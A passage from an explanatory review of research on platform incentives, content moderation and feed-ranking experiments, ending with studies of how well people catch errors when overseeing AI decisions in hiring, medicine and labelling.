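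In this example, the advertising company is too lenient and the subscription company is too strict. However, advertising companies moderate in more situations. They moderate whenever α is below √(2v), while subscription companies stop at a lower value of α because the fee has already driven away many mild users, and those who remain mind extreme posts less. Both types of company moderate in some cases where users as a whole would be better off without moderation.

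These comparisons leave out people like the shopkeeper, because the total benefit covers only the platform's users. Counting harm to outsiders would favour stricter rules. The comparisons also treat moderation as free, and including the cost of reviewers would favour laxer rules. Liu and colleagues add that strong network effects make moderation less likely, because everyone loses something when extreme users leave.

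*Social Media, Content Moderation, and Technology* (Liu, Yildirim and Zhang, 2021), an earlier version of the work, reached the more troubling result that an advertising company may prefer imperfect detection software even if perfect software costs nothing. Imperfect software gives some extreme users a chance of escaping removal, so they stay. If removal bothers people only a little, these users can outnumber the mild ones who leave. A subscription company would always choose the perfect software.

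Liu and colleagues also looked at 103 real platforms. Only two did not moderate at all, and both relied mainly on subscriptions. Among the rest, platforms funded by advertising tended to have less restrictive rules. These findings fit the model but are weak support for it, because just two platforms were unmoderated and people graded the written rules, not their enforcement.

### Content that is both harmful and engaging

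In Liu and colleagues' model, people leave when they see too many posts they dislike. But content can also make people worse off while keeping them on a platform longer. An argument in the comments, for example, may spoil someone's evening and still be hard to stop reading. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues describe such content as complementary to time on the platform, meaning that it lowers the total benefit a user gets but raises the benefit of staying one more minute.

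Suppose a woman spends 30 minutes a day on a calm feed and would pay $10 a month for it. On a feed with more quarrels, she spends 40 minutes a day but would pay only $6. If every user is like her, an advertising company earns a third more per user from the quarrelsome feed, so it earns more overall as long as fewer than a quarter of its users quit. A subscription company would choose the calm feed.

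Network effects weaken this argument for subscriptions. In the appendix, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues show that a subscription company may also display harmful content if the content makes users more active and their activity makes the platform more valuable to others. This result requires a large user base that is not very sensitive to price.

The appendix also shows that an advertising company may both promote harmful content and remove some of it. Users may like to see the company punish rule-breakers, so visible removals can attract them even while the ranking software promotes quarrels. A large moderation budget is therefore poor evidence that a company does not profit from harmful posts.

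### When companies misread what users want

Even a company that cares only about its users' welfare can make them worse off if it measures their welfare by how long they stay. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models each user as having two selves. The impulsive self continues to the next item whenever the current one appeals to it. The thoughtful self compares the platform with other ways to spend the time, but decides only when the impulsive self has not.

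Let v be the average value of an item and W the value of the time it takes. After each item, the thoughtful self still wants more with probability q, and the item hooks the impulsive self with probability p. The user first sees an average of 1/(1 − q) items that are worth having, and then another p/(1 − p) because she cannot stop. This gives

average session = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

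The table shows some examples with v = 2 and W = 1.

| Feed | q | p | Items per session | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Harder to stop | 0.9 | 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| Much harder to stop | 0.9 | 0.909 | 20 | 0 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.95 | 0 | 20 | 20 |

The last two feeds look identical to a company that records only session length, but one is worth 20 to the user and the other is worth nothing. If the company makes the worthless feed any harder to resist, the user is better off staying away. The company would see engagement rise steadily and then suddenly drop to zero.

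Items that are harder to resist may also be more enjoyable, in which case a moderate number of them can make users better off. Kleinberg and colleagues show that even then, the feed with the longest sessions leaves the user with no net benefit. The company in their model already has good intentions, so changing its incentives would not help. The company needs other information, such as whether users think they spent their time well.

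A similar bias affects decisions about safety. A company can count clicks and minutes every day, but prevented harm leaves no record. Suppose it tests a safety measure on a million users and compares them with another million. If people spend an average of 30 minutes a day on the platform, with a standard deviation of 40, one day of data is enough to detect a 1% fall in use. If the measure also reduces the share of posts that break the rules from 0.1% to 0.09%, reviewers would have to check about 1.5 million posts from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. At 360 posts a day, checking both groups would take one reviewer about 8,300 days.

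Managers will then see a definite loss of revenue and an uncertain gain in safety, although a 10% fall in violations may matter much more than a 1% fall in use. Some harms also take months to appear, and others affect people outside the test. Higher fines may not solve this problem, because the company still would not know which measures reduce its risk. A company can also overestimate the gain in safety. If it counts every deleted post as harm prevented, it will overrate a filter that mostly deletes harmless posts or posts that people have already stopped reading.

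### Why users may stay on a platform they wish did not exist

In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) argue that people may stay on a platform that makes them worse off because anyone who quits alone misses out on what everyone else is doing. The company then has less reason to improve the platform than if those users left. In what the paper calls a product market trap, people use a product because others do, but would be better off if nobody used it.

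Bursztyn and colleagues tested this in 2023 with more than 1,000 US college students. They asked TikTok and Instagram users how much money they would need to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. A computer would generate an offer, and a student selected for the study would receive it if it exceeded the lowest payment she had accepted. Exaggerating could not increase her payment and might lose her a good offer.

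The students then considered what payment they would want if the researchers also asked all the other participants at their university to quit for money. Finally, they chose between leaving things as they were and deactivating everyone's account, including their own, in choices where they might pay or be paid.

| | TikTok users | Instagram users |
|---|---|---|
| Average payment needed to quit alone | $55 | $47 |
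| Average payment needed if others are also asked to quit | $39 | $37 |
| Average amount they would pay for everyone to quit | $24 | $6 |
| Share who would pay for everyone to quit | 60% | 46% |

The fall from $55 to $39 measures network effects, since TikTok is worth less to a student when fewer people she knows use it. The change from needing $55 to being willing to pay $24 is evidence of a trap. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) reports that 83% of TikTok non-users would also pay for everyone to quit. The figure for Instagram was 56%, but that sample had only 25 non-users.

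The researchers repeated the experiment with map apps to check whether students simply disliked technology companies. Students valued these apps even when the choice affected everyone's access, and only 5% said they would prefer a world without them. When asked why they still used a platform they wished did not exist, 40% of TikTok users and 76% of Instagram users gave fear of missing out as their main reason.

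The dollar figures may not apply to users in general. Only 57% of the TikTok users and 46% of the Instagram users whom the researchers approached agreed to take part, and those who refused may like the platforms more. Even so, 39% of the Instagram users who refused said they would prefer a world without Instagram. The TikTok result also depends on how the question is asked. Although 60% of users would pay for everyone to quit for four weeks, only 33% said they would prefer a world without TikTok. For Instagram, the direct question gave a higher figure (57%) than the choices about money did.

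The experiment undermines the argument that people must be satisfied with a platform because they keep using it, though students were not asked whether they wanted stricter moderation. Bursztyn and colleagues point out that a company can even profit from making life worse for people who do not use its product, since this gives them a reason to join.

### How advertisers and users can discipline a platform

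Unlike users, advertisers can leave a platform without losing touch with friends, and they sometimes do. Madio and Quinn, in *Content moderation and advertising in social media platforms*, recall that many advertisers left YouTube in 2018 because they were worried about unsafe content, and YouTube responded with stricter rules. After Elon Musk took over Twitter in 2022, the media buyer GroupM classified it as high-risk, and many luxury brands paused their advertising or left.

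In Madio and Quinn's model, the platform earns money only from advertisers. An advertiser gains r for each user it reaches and suffers a loss of λ if the platform leaves all its unsafe but legal content up. Users gain φ from this content, or lose if φ is negative. In the version that Madio and Quinn solve in full, the company moderates nothing if

λ ≤ rφ,

which means that the extra audience the content attracts is worth at least as much to advertisers as the damage to their reputation. If users dislike the content too, the company always removes at least some of it.

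How much the company removes depends on the cost of moderation. With one set of Madio and Quinn's illustrative values (r and the value of safe content both 0.9, a nuisance cost from advertisements of 0.5, and φ = 0.05), a company with a moderation cost of 0.2 removes more as advertisers become more sensitive, until it removes everything. At a cost of 0.5, it never removes more than about 13%, and it removes less once advertisers become very sensitive, because they then pay too little to justify the expense of winning them back. Cheaper detection could therefore make pressure from advertisers much more effective.

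Advertisers' interests differ from the public's. Madio and Quinn find that a platform may moderate too much when advertisers strongly dislike some content and users hardly care about it. A platform might hide war reporting for this reason. They also find that a tax on advertising revenue reduces moderation, because the platform then keeps less of what each advertiser pays.

In Madio and Quinn's model, fiercer competition for users tends to make moderation laxer. Banchio, Decarolis and colleagues (2026), in *Contestability and the Optimal Regulation of Social Media Platforms*, study two platforms that compete through the share of harmful but engaging content they show. They find that campaigns to raise awareness of such content can benefit all users but may also increase the dominant platform's market share.

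Users seem to react weakly to some changes in quality. In the 2026 advertising study, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,810 US Facebook users who had installed a browser extension. For some of them, the extension hid 82% of the advertisements for six weeks. This increased their time on Facebook by only 6%, and the researchers found little sign of switching between platforms. People might respond more strongly to scams or threats than to ordinary advertisements, but the result suggests that a company can make its service considerably more annoying before many people leave.

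In the same study's simulations, advertising was about as profitable as subscriptions and left users better off, because people mind paying much more than seeing advertisements. This is a reason not to treat subscriptions as an easy remedy. However, the comparison holds the quality of the content constant, so it leaves out advertising's effect on quality, which is what worries its critics most.

These models apply only partly to AI assistants. An assistant usually answers one person at a time, so other people's extreme posts do not drive mild users away, and a person who quits does not lose touch with friends. Each answer also uses computing power, so a company that charges a flat monthly fee earns less from people who talk to its assistant for longer. A company that sells advertising in the conversation would gain from longer conversations, as in the models. Either company could mistake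 long conversations for useful ones.

### Observations that would tell the models apart

Several of these explanations could be true of the same company, but they lead to different expectations.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisers impose discipline (Madio and Quinn) | Moderation tightens after brands leave, especially on topics they dislike | A long boycott changes nothing |
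| Moderation attracts mild users (Liu and colleagues) | Removing extreme posts increases the number of users | The number of users falls |
| Harmful content prolongs use (Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues) | Removing it reduces time spent but raises what people would pay | People spend less time and would also pay less |
| The company misreads its users (Kleinberg and colleagues) | People regret long sessions even on a service without advertising | Longer sessions go with greater satisfaction |
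| Users are in a trap (Bursztyn and colleagues) | People lose by quitting alone but gain when their whole group quits | They are no better off when everyone quits |
| The company cannot see prevented harm | Spending on control rises after measurement improves, with fines unchanged | Better measurement makes no difference |

Time spent is the easiest of these to observe. In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez Durán and colleagues (2022) found that it fell when they hid toxic posts. This is consistent with the idea that harmful content prolongs use, but people also spend less time on a feed when it loses posts they enjoyed. To tell these cases apart, researchers also need to measure how much people value the platform before and after the change. A fall in time spent also would not rule out the mechanism that Liu and colleagues describe, because hiding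 posts from a few volunteers cannot show whether a milder platform would attract new users.

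## Experiments that change the feed

The best way to find out what a change in ranking does is to make it for some randomly chosen users and leave everyone else's feed alone. Because the groups are random, any difference between them afterwards is probably due to the change.

Researchers can change a feed with or without help from the company that runs it. A company can offer large samples and data from phones, but it decides which experiments to allow. Independent researchers can ask volunteers to install a browser extension, a small program that intercepts posts before they appear on screen. The extension sends the posts to the researchers' server, which reorders, hides or adds some and returns the new feed within a few seconds. This method works only in a desktop browser, although people do most of their scrolling on phones.

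Many of these experiments measure affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel towards supporters of their own party than towards supporters of the other. They often use a feeling thermometer, on which people rate a group from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Researchers often express effects in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's scores vary. An effect of 0.1 standard deviations would move a typical person from the middle of the group to about the 54th percentile.

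### What engagement ranking selects

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared two versions of each participant's Twitter feed. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 US users. A browser extension collected the ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person first, and the researchers obtained the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then answered questions about all these tweets mixed in random order. The Center for Human-Compatible AI at UC Berkeley funded the work.

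Participants rated the tweets selected by Twitter's ranking 0.47 standard deviations angrier than the newest tweets, and the gap was 0.75 among political tweets. The selected tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to the other side, by 0.24 standard deviations each. After reading them, people felt 0.17 standard deviations worse about the other party and slightly better about their own.

Milli and colleagues asked participants whether they would like to see more tweets of the same kind. Overall, participants only slightly preferred the ranked tweets to the newest ones (by 0.06 standard deviations), and they liked the ranked political tweets less than the newest political tweets (by 0.18). Yet Twitter's own tests had found that the ranking made people spend more time on the service. These results fit Kleinberg and colleagues' warning that long sessions are a poor guide to what users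 want.

A platform could instead rank posts by what people say they want. Milli and colleagues simulated this by picking the ten tweets each person had rated highest from about twenty. The feed was less angry and less partisan, but mostly because it contained fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents. It showed less hostility towards the reader's own side but about as much towards the other side. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without such hostility, the feed became much less hostile and did not show people more of their own side. Asking users is therefore not neutral, since somebody still has to decide how much weight to give hostility towards outsiders.

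### Switching the ranking off and on

Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, replaced the ranked feed with the newest posts first for some of the consenting users in their sample during the 2020 US election, and followed them for three months. The sample had more than 20,000 people on Facebook and a similar number on Instagram. The study was part of a partnership between Meta and academics that was expected to produce as many as sixteen papers, according to Hendrix (2023), in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*. Meta paid the research costs but did not pay the academics.

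Guess and colleagues found that users given a chronological feed spent substantially less time on both platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, but on Facebook they saw less uncivil content. The change had no detectable effect on polarisation or political attitudes. The Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?* reports that the partnership's experiments with fewer reshared posts and fewer posts from like-minded sources also left attitudes unchanged.

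Critics later questioned the comparison between the chronological and ranked feeds. Around the start of November 2020, midway through the experiment, Meta introduced 63 emergency or "break glass" changes to make untrustworthy election news less visible. Bagchi, Grabowicz and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that these changes had altered the comparison group's ranked feed. According to University College Dublin, they found that the emergency ranking reduced users' views of misinformation. Guess and colleagues had acknowledged in their article that another ranking system might have given different results, but had not reported the emergency changes.

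This criticism matters most for the finding about untrustworthy sources. If Meta had temporarily cleaned up the ranked feed, the chronological feed would look worse beside it than beside Facebook's usual ranking. The criticism matters less for the finding on attitudes, though an unusually clean ranked feed would make any benefit of switching to the chronological feed harder to detect.

The emergency changes are evidence that Meta could steer its feed when it chose to. But the exact timing and effects of most of the 63 measures are not public, so outsiders know much less about them than Meta does. The critics complained about this in a letter quoted in Tech Policy Press' *We Know a Little About Meta's Break Glass Measures*.

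A later experiment suggests another reason why switching off an algorithm may leave attitudes unchanged. In 2023, users of X (formerly Twitter) could choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned US users to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The researchers worked independently of X, with funding from the Swiss National Science Foundation, and 4,965 people completed the study.

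About 1,200 of these people had been using the chronological feed beforehand. Those who switched to the ranked feed became more conservative on policy and current events, by 0.12 standard deviations on a combined index. 25% of them called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The other group, about 3,800 people, had been using the ranked feed, and switching it off had no detectable effect on their views. This group was three times as large, so a small sample is unlikely to explain the difference in results.

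Gauthier and colleagues think the accounts people follow explain this. The ranked feed showed more posts by political activists and fewer than half as many by news organisations. Conservative posts were about 20% more likely to appear there, and liberal posts 3% more likely. People who switched to the ranked feed began following more conservative activists, and turning the algorithm off does not undo those follows. Their chronological feeds afterwards contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched.

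However, users were not randomly assigned to their feeds before the study, so people who had chosen a chronological feed may differ from other users in ways the surveys did not capture, such as a stronger wish to control what they see. The shift in opinion also came mainly from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed. Neither switch had a detectable effect on affective polarisation or on which party people supported.

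### Moving particular posts up or down

Switching between a ranked feed and a chronological one changes many things at once. Researchers can now make much more specific changes by using language models to judge each post as it loads.

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports a ten-day experiment on X with 1,256 US users before the 2024 election. The researchers used a language model to check every political post for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. They classed a post as hostile if it had at least four of the features. Such posts made up about a tenth of what participants saw.

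After three days without changes, the software moved hostile posts far down one group's feeds, which cut that group's exposure to them by 91% compared with a group whose feeds stayed the same. In a parallel experiment, other participants saw 23% more hostile posts than their comparison group. The first experiment didn't remove any posts because removal might raise concerns about censorship, co-author Chenyan Jia told Northeastern University.

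Seeing fewer hostile posts for a week made people 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on the 100-degree thermometer, and seeing more made them 2.5 degrees colder. These averages are uncertain, and the first could plausibly be anywhere from 0.15 to 4 degrees. But the two experiments moved feelings in opposite directions by similar amounts, which makes a chance result less likely. People who saw fewer hostile posts also reported less anger and sadness while scrolling, though this difference had disappeared by the final survey. Three quarters of participants said the extension had not affected their experience of X.

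Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested whether results like this would last longer and appear on other platforms. They held a competition for new ranking methods, chose three entries and added two methods of their own. Between September 2024 and February 2025, they used a browser extension to test these methods on Facebook, X and Reddit with 9,386 US users, including a comparison group. The "prosocial" rankers all used AI models to identify posts.

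| Ranker | What it did to the feed | Change in affective polarisation (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts showing compassion, curiosity or reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults and moral outrage | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defied stereotypes of liberals or conservatives | Not significant |
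| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both parties' supporters to value | Not significant |
| Add News | Inserted posts from 95 credible news sources with varied politics | −0.044 |

Across all five rankers, polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations. On the thermometer, the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other shrank by 1.5 degrees. US polarisation has been growing by about 0.6 degrees a year, so this would undo about two and a half years of growth. Part of the change came from people feeling less warmth towards their own party, which not everyone would count as an improvement. The rankers had no detectable effect on well-being, knowledge of the news or support for political violence.

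An effect this small deserves some suspicion. The researchers planned to report ten main outcomes. If the rankers did nothing and the outcomes were unrelated, there would still be a 40% chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level. However, four of the five rankers had the stated aim of reducing polarisation, and the estimates for all five were in the same direction. Dropouts are another concern, because 17,095 people installed the extension and only 3,739 answered the final survey, though Stray and colleagues found no sign that people left some groups more than others.

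The funders included Google's Jigsaw unit, Project Liberty, Reset.Tech, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. Jigsaw also supplied the classifiers for the two "bridging" rankers and helped pay for those parts of the experiment, so it had an interest in the rankers' success. The researchers removed one of its classifiers, which was meant to recognise nuance, after an early check showed that it mostly responded to the length of a comment. They did not systematically validate the language model's predictions of what Republicans and Democrats would value, so a ranker could work as designed and still promote the wrong posts.

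### What a calmer feed costs in use

The drawbacks of changing a feed depend heavily on how it is changed. Kalra (2025) studied 8 million users of a TikTok-like platform in India and replaced personalised recommendations with random posts for some of them. Their exposure to toxic posts, such as hateful content about minorities, fell by 27%, but they used the platform 35% less. If the 27% refers to the number of toxic posts, these users saw slightly more of them for the time they spent. They also shared a larger proportion of the toxic posts they saw. On these figures, random selection is a poor safety measure, because it ignores what the platform knows about users' interests and does little to single out harmful posts.

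Chronological feeds have a similar weakness. In an experiment on X by Gauthier and colleagues, 77% of the people who stayed on the chronological feed said they used the platform at least as much as before, compared with 82% of those who switched to the ranked feed. Switching the ranking off reduced engagement by only 0.06 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. On Facebook and Instagram, the chronological feed substantially reduced the time people spent on the platforms.

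Hiding only toxic posts is a much fairer test of whether harm itself is profitable. ProMarket's *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media* (2025) describes a six-week field experiment in which Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues did this on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube, with 742 users. People whose extension hid toxic posts spent less time on the platforms, saw fewer advertisements and wrote posts that were less toxic. In a separate survey experiment, the researchers found evidence that toxicity makes people curious, so a user may open an ugly argument without having wished for one. This makes it somewhat less likely that use fell only because people missed posts they enjoyed.

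Moving hostile posts down in X feeds reduced users' activity so little that detecting the drop depended on the analysis. In their 2024 draft, Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in time spent, likes or shares. In the published version, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), they found that people with calmer feeds spent somewhat less time on X and liked fewer posts, as The Decoder reported in *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*. These people saw fewer posts overall but reacted to a slightly higher proportion of them, according to ScienceBlog.

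The five prosocial rankers reduced daily use by about 22 seconds on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit, but increased it by 19 seconds on X. Not every ranker had this effect on X, where Diverse Approval reduced use. Stray and colleagues conclude that a platform's existing ranking is not always the best available even for its own business. X may have been able to hold people's attention longer by showing them less divisive posts. However, the extension could not measure phone use, so the increase might also reflect some people moving from one device or platform to another.

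The same experiment shows that a feed can be better for society and less pleasant for the user. Stray and colleagues asked people about their recent experiences on the platforms, such as meaningful connections, useful things they had learned and content that upset them. The combined score for these experiences fell by 0.038 standard deviations. Add News and Challenging Stereotypes, which brought in posts from accounts people did not follow, accounted for most of the fall. Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic reduced polarisation without a significant fall in this score. A regulator who wanted all platforms to add news would therefore have to justify both a less pleasant feed for users and the cost to shareholders.

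### Why the results seem to clash

News reports have cited these studies as proof both that algorithms polarise people and that they do not. Looking at the studies' comparisons together resolves much of the disagreement.

| Experiment | Comparison | When researchers measured attitudes | What they measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Chronological feed instead of ranked | During three months | Polarisation and political attitudes | No effect detected |
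| Gauthier and colleagues | Ranked feed instead of chronological | After seven weeks | Views on policy and current events | 0.12 standard deviations more conservative |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Chronological feed instead of ranked | After seven weeks | The same views | No effect detected |
| Milli and colleagues | Ranked tweets and newest tweets | Right after each tweet | Feelings about the other party | 0.17 standard deviations worse for ranked tweets |
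| Piccardi and colleagues | Hostile posts lower in the feed | After one week | Warmth towards the other party | 2.1 degrees warmer |
| Stray and colleagues | Five new rankers instead of the default | After three to four months | Gap in warmth between the parties | 1.5 degrees smaller |

The outcomes these experiments measure differ in how easily they change. A hostile tweet can make a reader resent the other party for a minute without changing how he feels about it a month later. An opinion about a current court case is easier to shift than loyalty to a party. The ranked feed on X changed views on the news but not affective polarisation, so a study that had measured only polarisation would have reported no political effect. Even the two thermometer results are not directly comparable, because the 2.1 degrees covers only feelings about the other party, while the 1.5 degrees includes cooler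 feelings about one's own.

A chronological feed also differs greatly from a calmer ranked one. On Facebook, it showed users fewer uncivil posts but more political and untrustworthy ones, and the effects of these changes may have cancelled out. Finding no effect from a chronological feed is therefore weak evidence about the effect of targeting hostile posts directly.

Small effects are also hard to tell apart from no effect at all. If a researcher surveys two groups of n people once, the smallest effect she has an 80% chance of detecting is roughly

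2.8 × √(2/n) standard deviations.

With 1,000 people in each group, the smallest effect an experiment can reliably detect is 0.125 standard deviations. Detecting an effect of 0.027 would take about 21,500 people in each group. Surveying the same people before and after the change reduces this to about 7,700 if their two answers have a correlation of 0.8. The results of an experiment that finds no effect may therefore be fairly consistent with those of one that finds an effect of 0.027.

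Even effects this small can matter, because a platform can apply a change of one or two degrees, hardly noticeable in one person, to everyone and keep applying it. Stray and colleagues cite a review of other methods of reducing polarisation, which found an average gain of 5.4 degrees. Most of those methods were single sessions, and it is doubtful that their effects last or that anyone could deliver them to a whole country.

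### From a few volunteers to a whole platform

These experiments leave little doubt that people can steer a feed. The effects on attitudes range from none detected to modest, and some improvements to the feed lead people to use it less. It is much harder to predict what would happen if a platform made the same changes for all its users.

Stray and colleagues expect larger effects from a platform-wide change than from an experiment, for two reasons. First, each person's feed depends on what other people write. Suppose a calmer feed leads people to write 10% fewer hostile posts (an invented figure). In an experiment with 1,000 participants, almost nobody else would notice, and the participants' own feeds would still be full of posts by people who had not taken part. On a whole platform, everyone's feed would be drawn from a pool with 10% fewer hostile posts. Second, politicians and journalists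 might change how they write if anger no longer brought them an audience.

The effects could also be smaller. Once people know what the software rewards, they will write for it. If a classifier scores long posts as nuanced, for example, people would soon write longer insults. Volunteers in an experiment have no reason to try this, and the people they follow do not know about the experiment. The loss of use might change too. Users who are bored by a calmer feed can easily move to a livelier platform, but they would have fewer alternatives if all the large platforms had to make the same change. The platform might also gain mild users, as in Liu and colleagues' model.

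Most of the experiments concern American adults and politics, so they leave out many of the harms that worry the public. They cannot show, for example, whether a different feed would protect teenagers from content about self-harm. They also cannot detect rare harms. If a feed drew one user in 100,000 into a serious fraud each year, a study of 9,386 people would probably not include a single case. The prosocial rankers did not move uncaptioned photos and videos, because the software could judge only text, so the results may not carry over to services built around video.

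Independent researchers also see only the posts that a platform's ranking software selects. They can reorder these posts, but they cannot find out which internal setting produced them or whether the company changed it during the experiment. The company could test a new setting on everybody in one region and compare the results with a similar region, but outsiders cannot do that without its cooperation. Munger, in *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?*, argues that nobody will be able to repeat even the 2020 partnership, because the environment at Meta and other technology companies has changed so much since then.

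## Experiments on people who check automated decisions

To deal with the problem of scale, many laws and companies require a person to check what the machine decides. This helps only if the person notices the machine's mistakes and corrects them. Psychologists use the term automation bias for people's tendency to accept a machine's output even when they could see that it is wrong. For example, a pilot may act on a false alarm, or overlook a fault because no alarm sounded.

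In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 laws, guidelines and manuals that call for people to oversee software that governments use. Some only forbid decisions by software alone, a rule an office can satisfy by having a clerk click "approve". Others leave officials free to reject the software's advice. The strictest call for "meaningful" oversight but do not define the term.

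Green's first claim is that people seldom provide the oversight these policies expect. Police in London who used live facial recognition believed its matches were correct about three times as often as they were. US judges often overrule software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, but frequently to jail people it recommended releasing. In a counterexample Green cites, child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their software's errors.

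Green's second claim is that requiring oversight can make a flawed system look acceptable. In *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis*, for example, the state's supreme court had concerns about errors and bias in a risk score, but let judges use it in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. Johann Laux, who studies human oversight, said on an Oxford Internet Institute podcast that people tend to trust an AI system more when they hear that a human is involved. This trust is misplaced if the human rarely catches mistakes.

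### Professionals overseeing a discriminatory AI

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested Green's first claim on 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*).

The applicants were 528 members of the public, who had spent five minutes adding up numbers and had decided how much of a small loan to repay. The researchers trained two kinds of AI on the applicants' results: a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a "generic" AI that took account of them and favoured men and Germans. Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, with advice from one of the AIs or none, and earned more if a chosen applicant had performed well. The researchers warned professionals who had the generic AI that relying on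 it could lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one. Without AI, they somewhat favoured women. They no longer did so with the fair AI, and with the discriminatory one they discriminated against women and were also less likely to choose Italians.

Yet even when the AI's recommendation clearly favored one applicant, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. The professionals earned no more than people without AI, though most would have earned more by always following its advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the result as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias.

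People can ignore most of an AI's advice and still pass on its bias, because their own deviations go in many directions while the AI's bias is always in the same direction. Suppose people choose the woman in 520 of 1,000 pairs. If the AI's advice switches 50 of those choices to the man, they choose her in only 470. In this experiment, decisions made with human oversight lost much of the benefit of the AI's accuracy but still reflected some of its bias.

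The stakes were small, about €4 to €6 per person, and the professionals were paid for performance, not fairness. But these incentives may be fairly realistic. In follow-up interviews with 13 of the professionals, participants said they represented their employer's perspective and were not willing to challenge its guidelines.

### How often experts accept wrong advice

Medicine has produced some of the clearest measurements, because researchers can compare each answer with a known diagnosis. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build the radiologists' trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

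| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the AI was right | Rated correctly when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

These figures do not show how the radiologists would have done without AI. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that wrong advice reduced accuracy well below the no-AI baseline in a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals.

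Training does not seem to solve the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions. About 70% did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into the suggestions for three cases.

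Doctors given correct suggestions scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points, with a plausible range of 8 to 20. Since only half of the flawed group's cases contained errors, the loss on those cases was probably about 28 points.

The effect was much smaller in an experiment on pathology. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with AI. The AI improved their estimates overall, but in about 7% of cases an expert who had been right alone switched to a wrong answer after seeing the AI's prediction. Earlier studies in other medical fields had found rates of 6% to 11%.

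The figures differ partly because the 7% includes only experts who abandoned a correct answer they had already given, while the mammogram study counts every wrong rating. The setting may matter too. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Five of the nine used paid online workers who had no stake in the task. All four that found no bias, and three that found much weaker evidence of it, had experts doing work that matched their real jobs.

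*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real clinics in which software could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had received a chatbot's assessment from the notes of those who had not. This suggests that the doctors did not simply copy the chatbot, but it doesn't show that they would have noticed its mistakes.

An experiment can also show that an AI improves people's work without showing that people correct the AI's mistakes. The pathologists studied by Rosbach and colleagues did better with the AI than without it, which is a good reason to give them one. To find out whether the pathologists oversee the AI effectively, researchers would have to compare their final answers with the AI's own answers.

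### Checking labels for errors

None of these experiments involved content moderators. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to their work, with an experiment on 2,784 online workers in the US. Each worker looked at ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports and judged whether a figure supposedly extracted by AI was correct. As in moderation, they applied written rules to one item after another. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves so they could control the errors.

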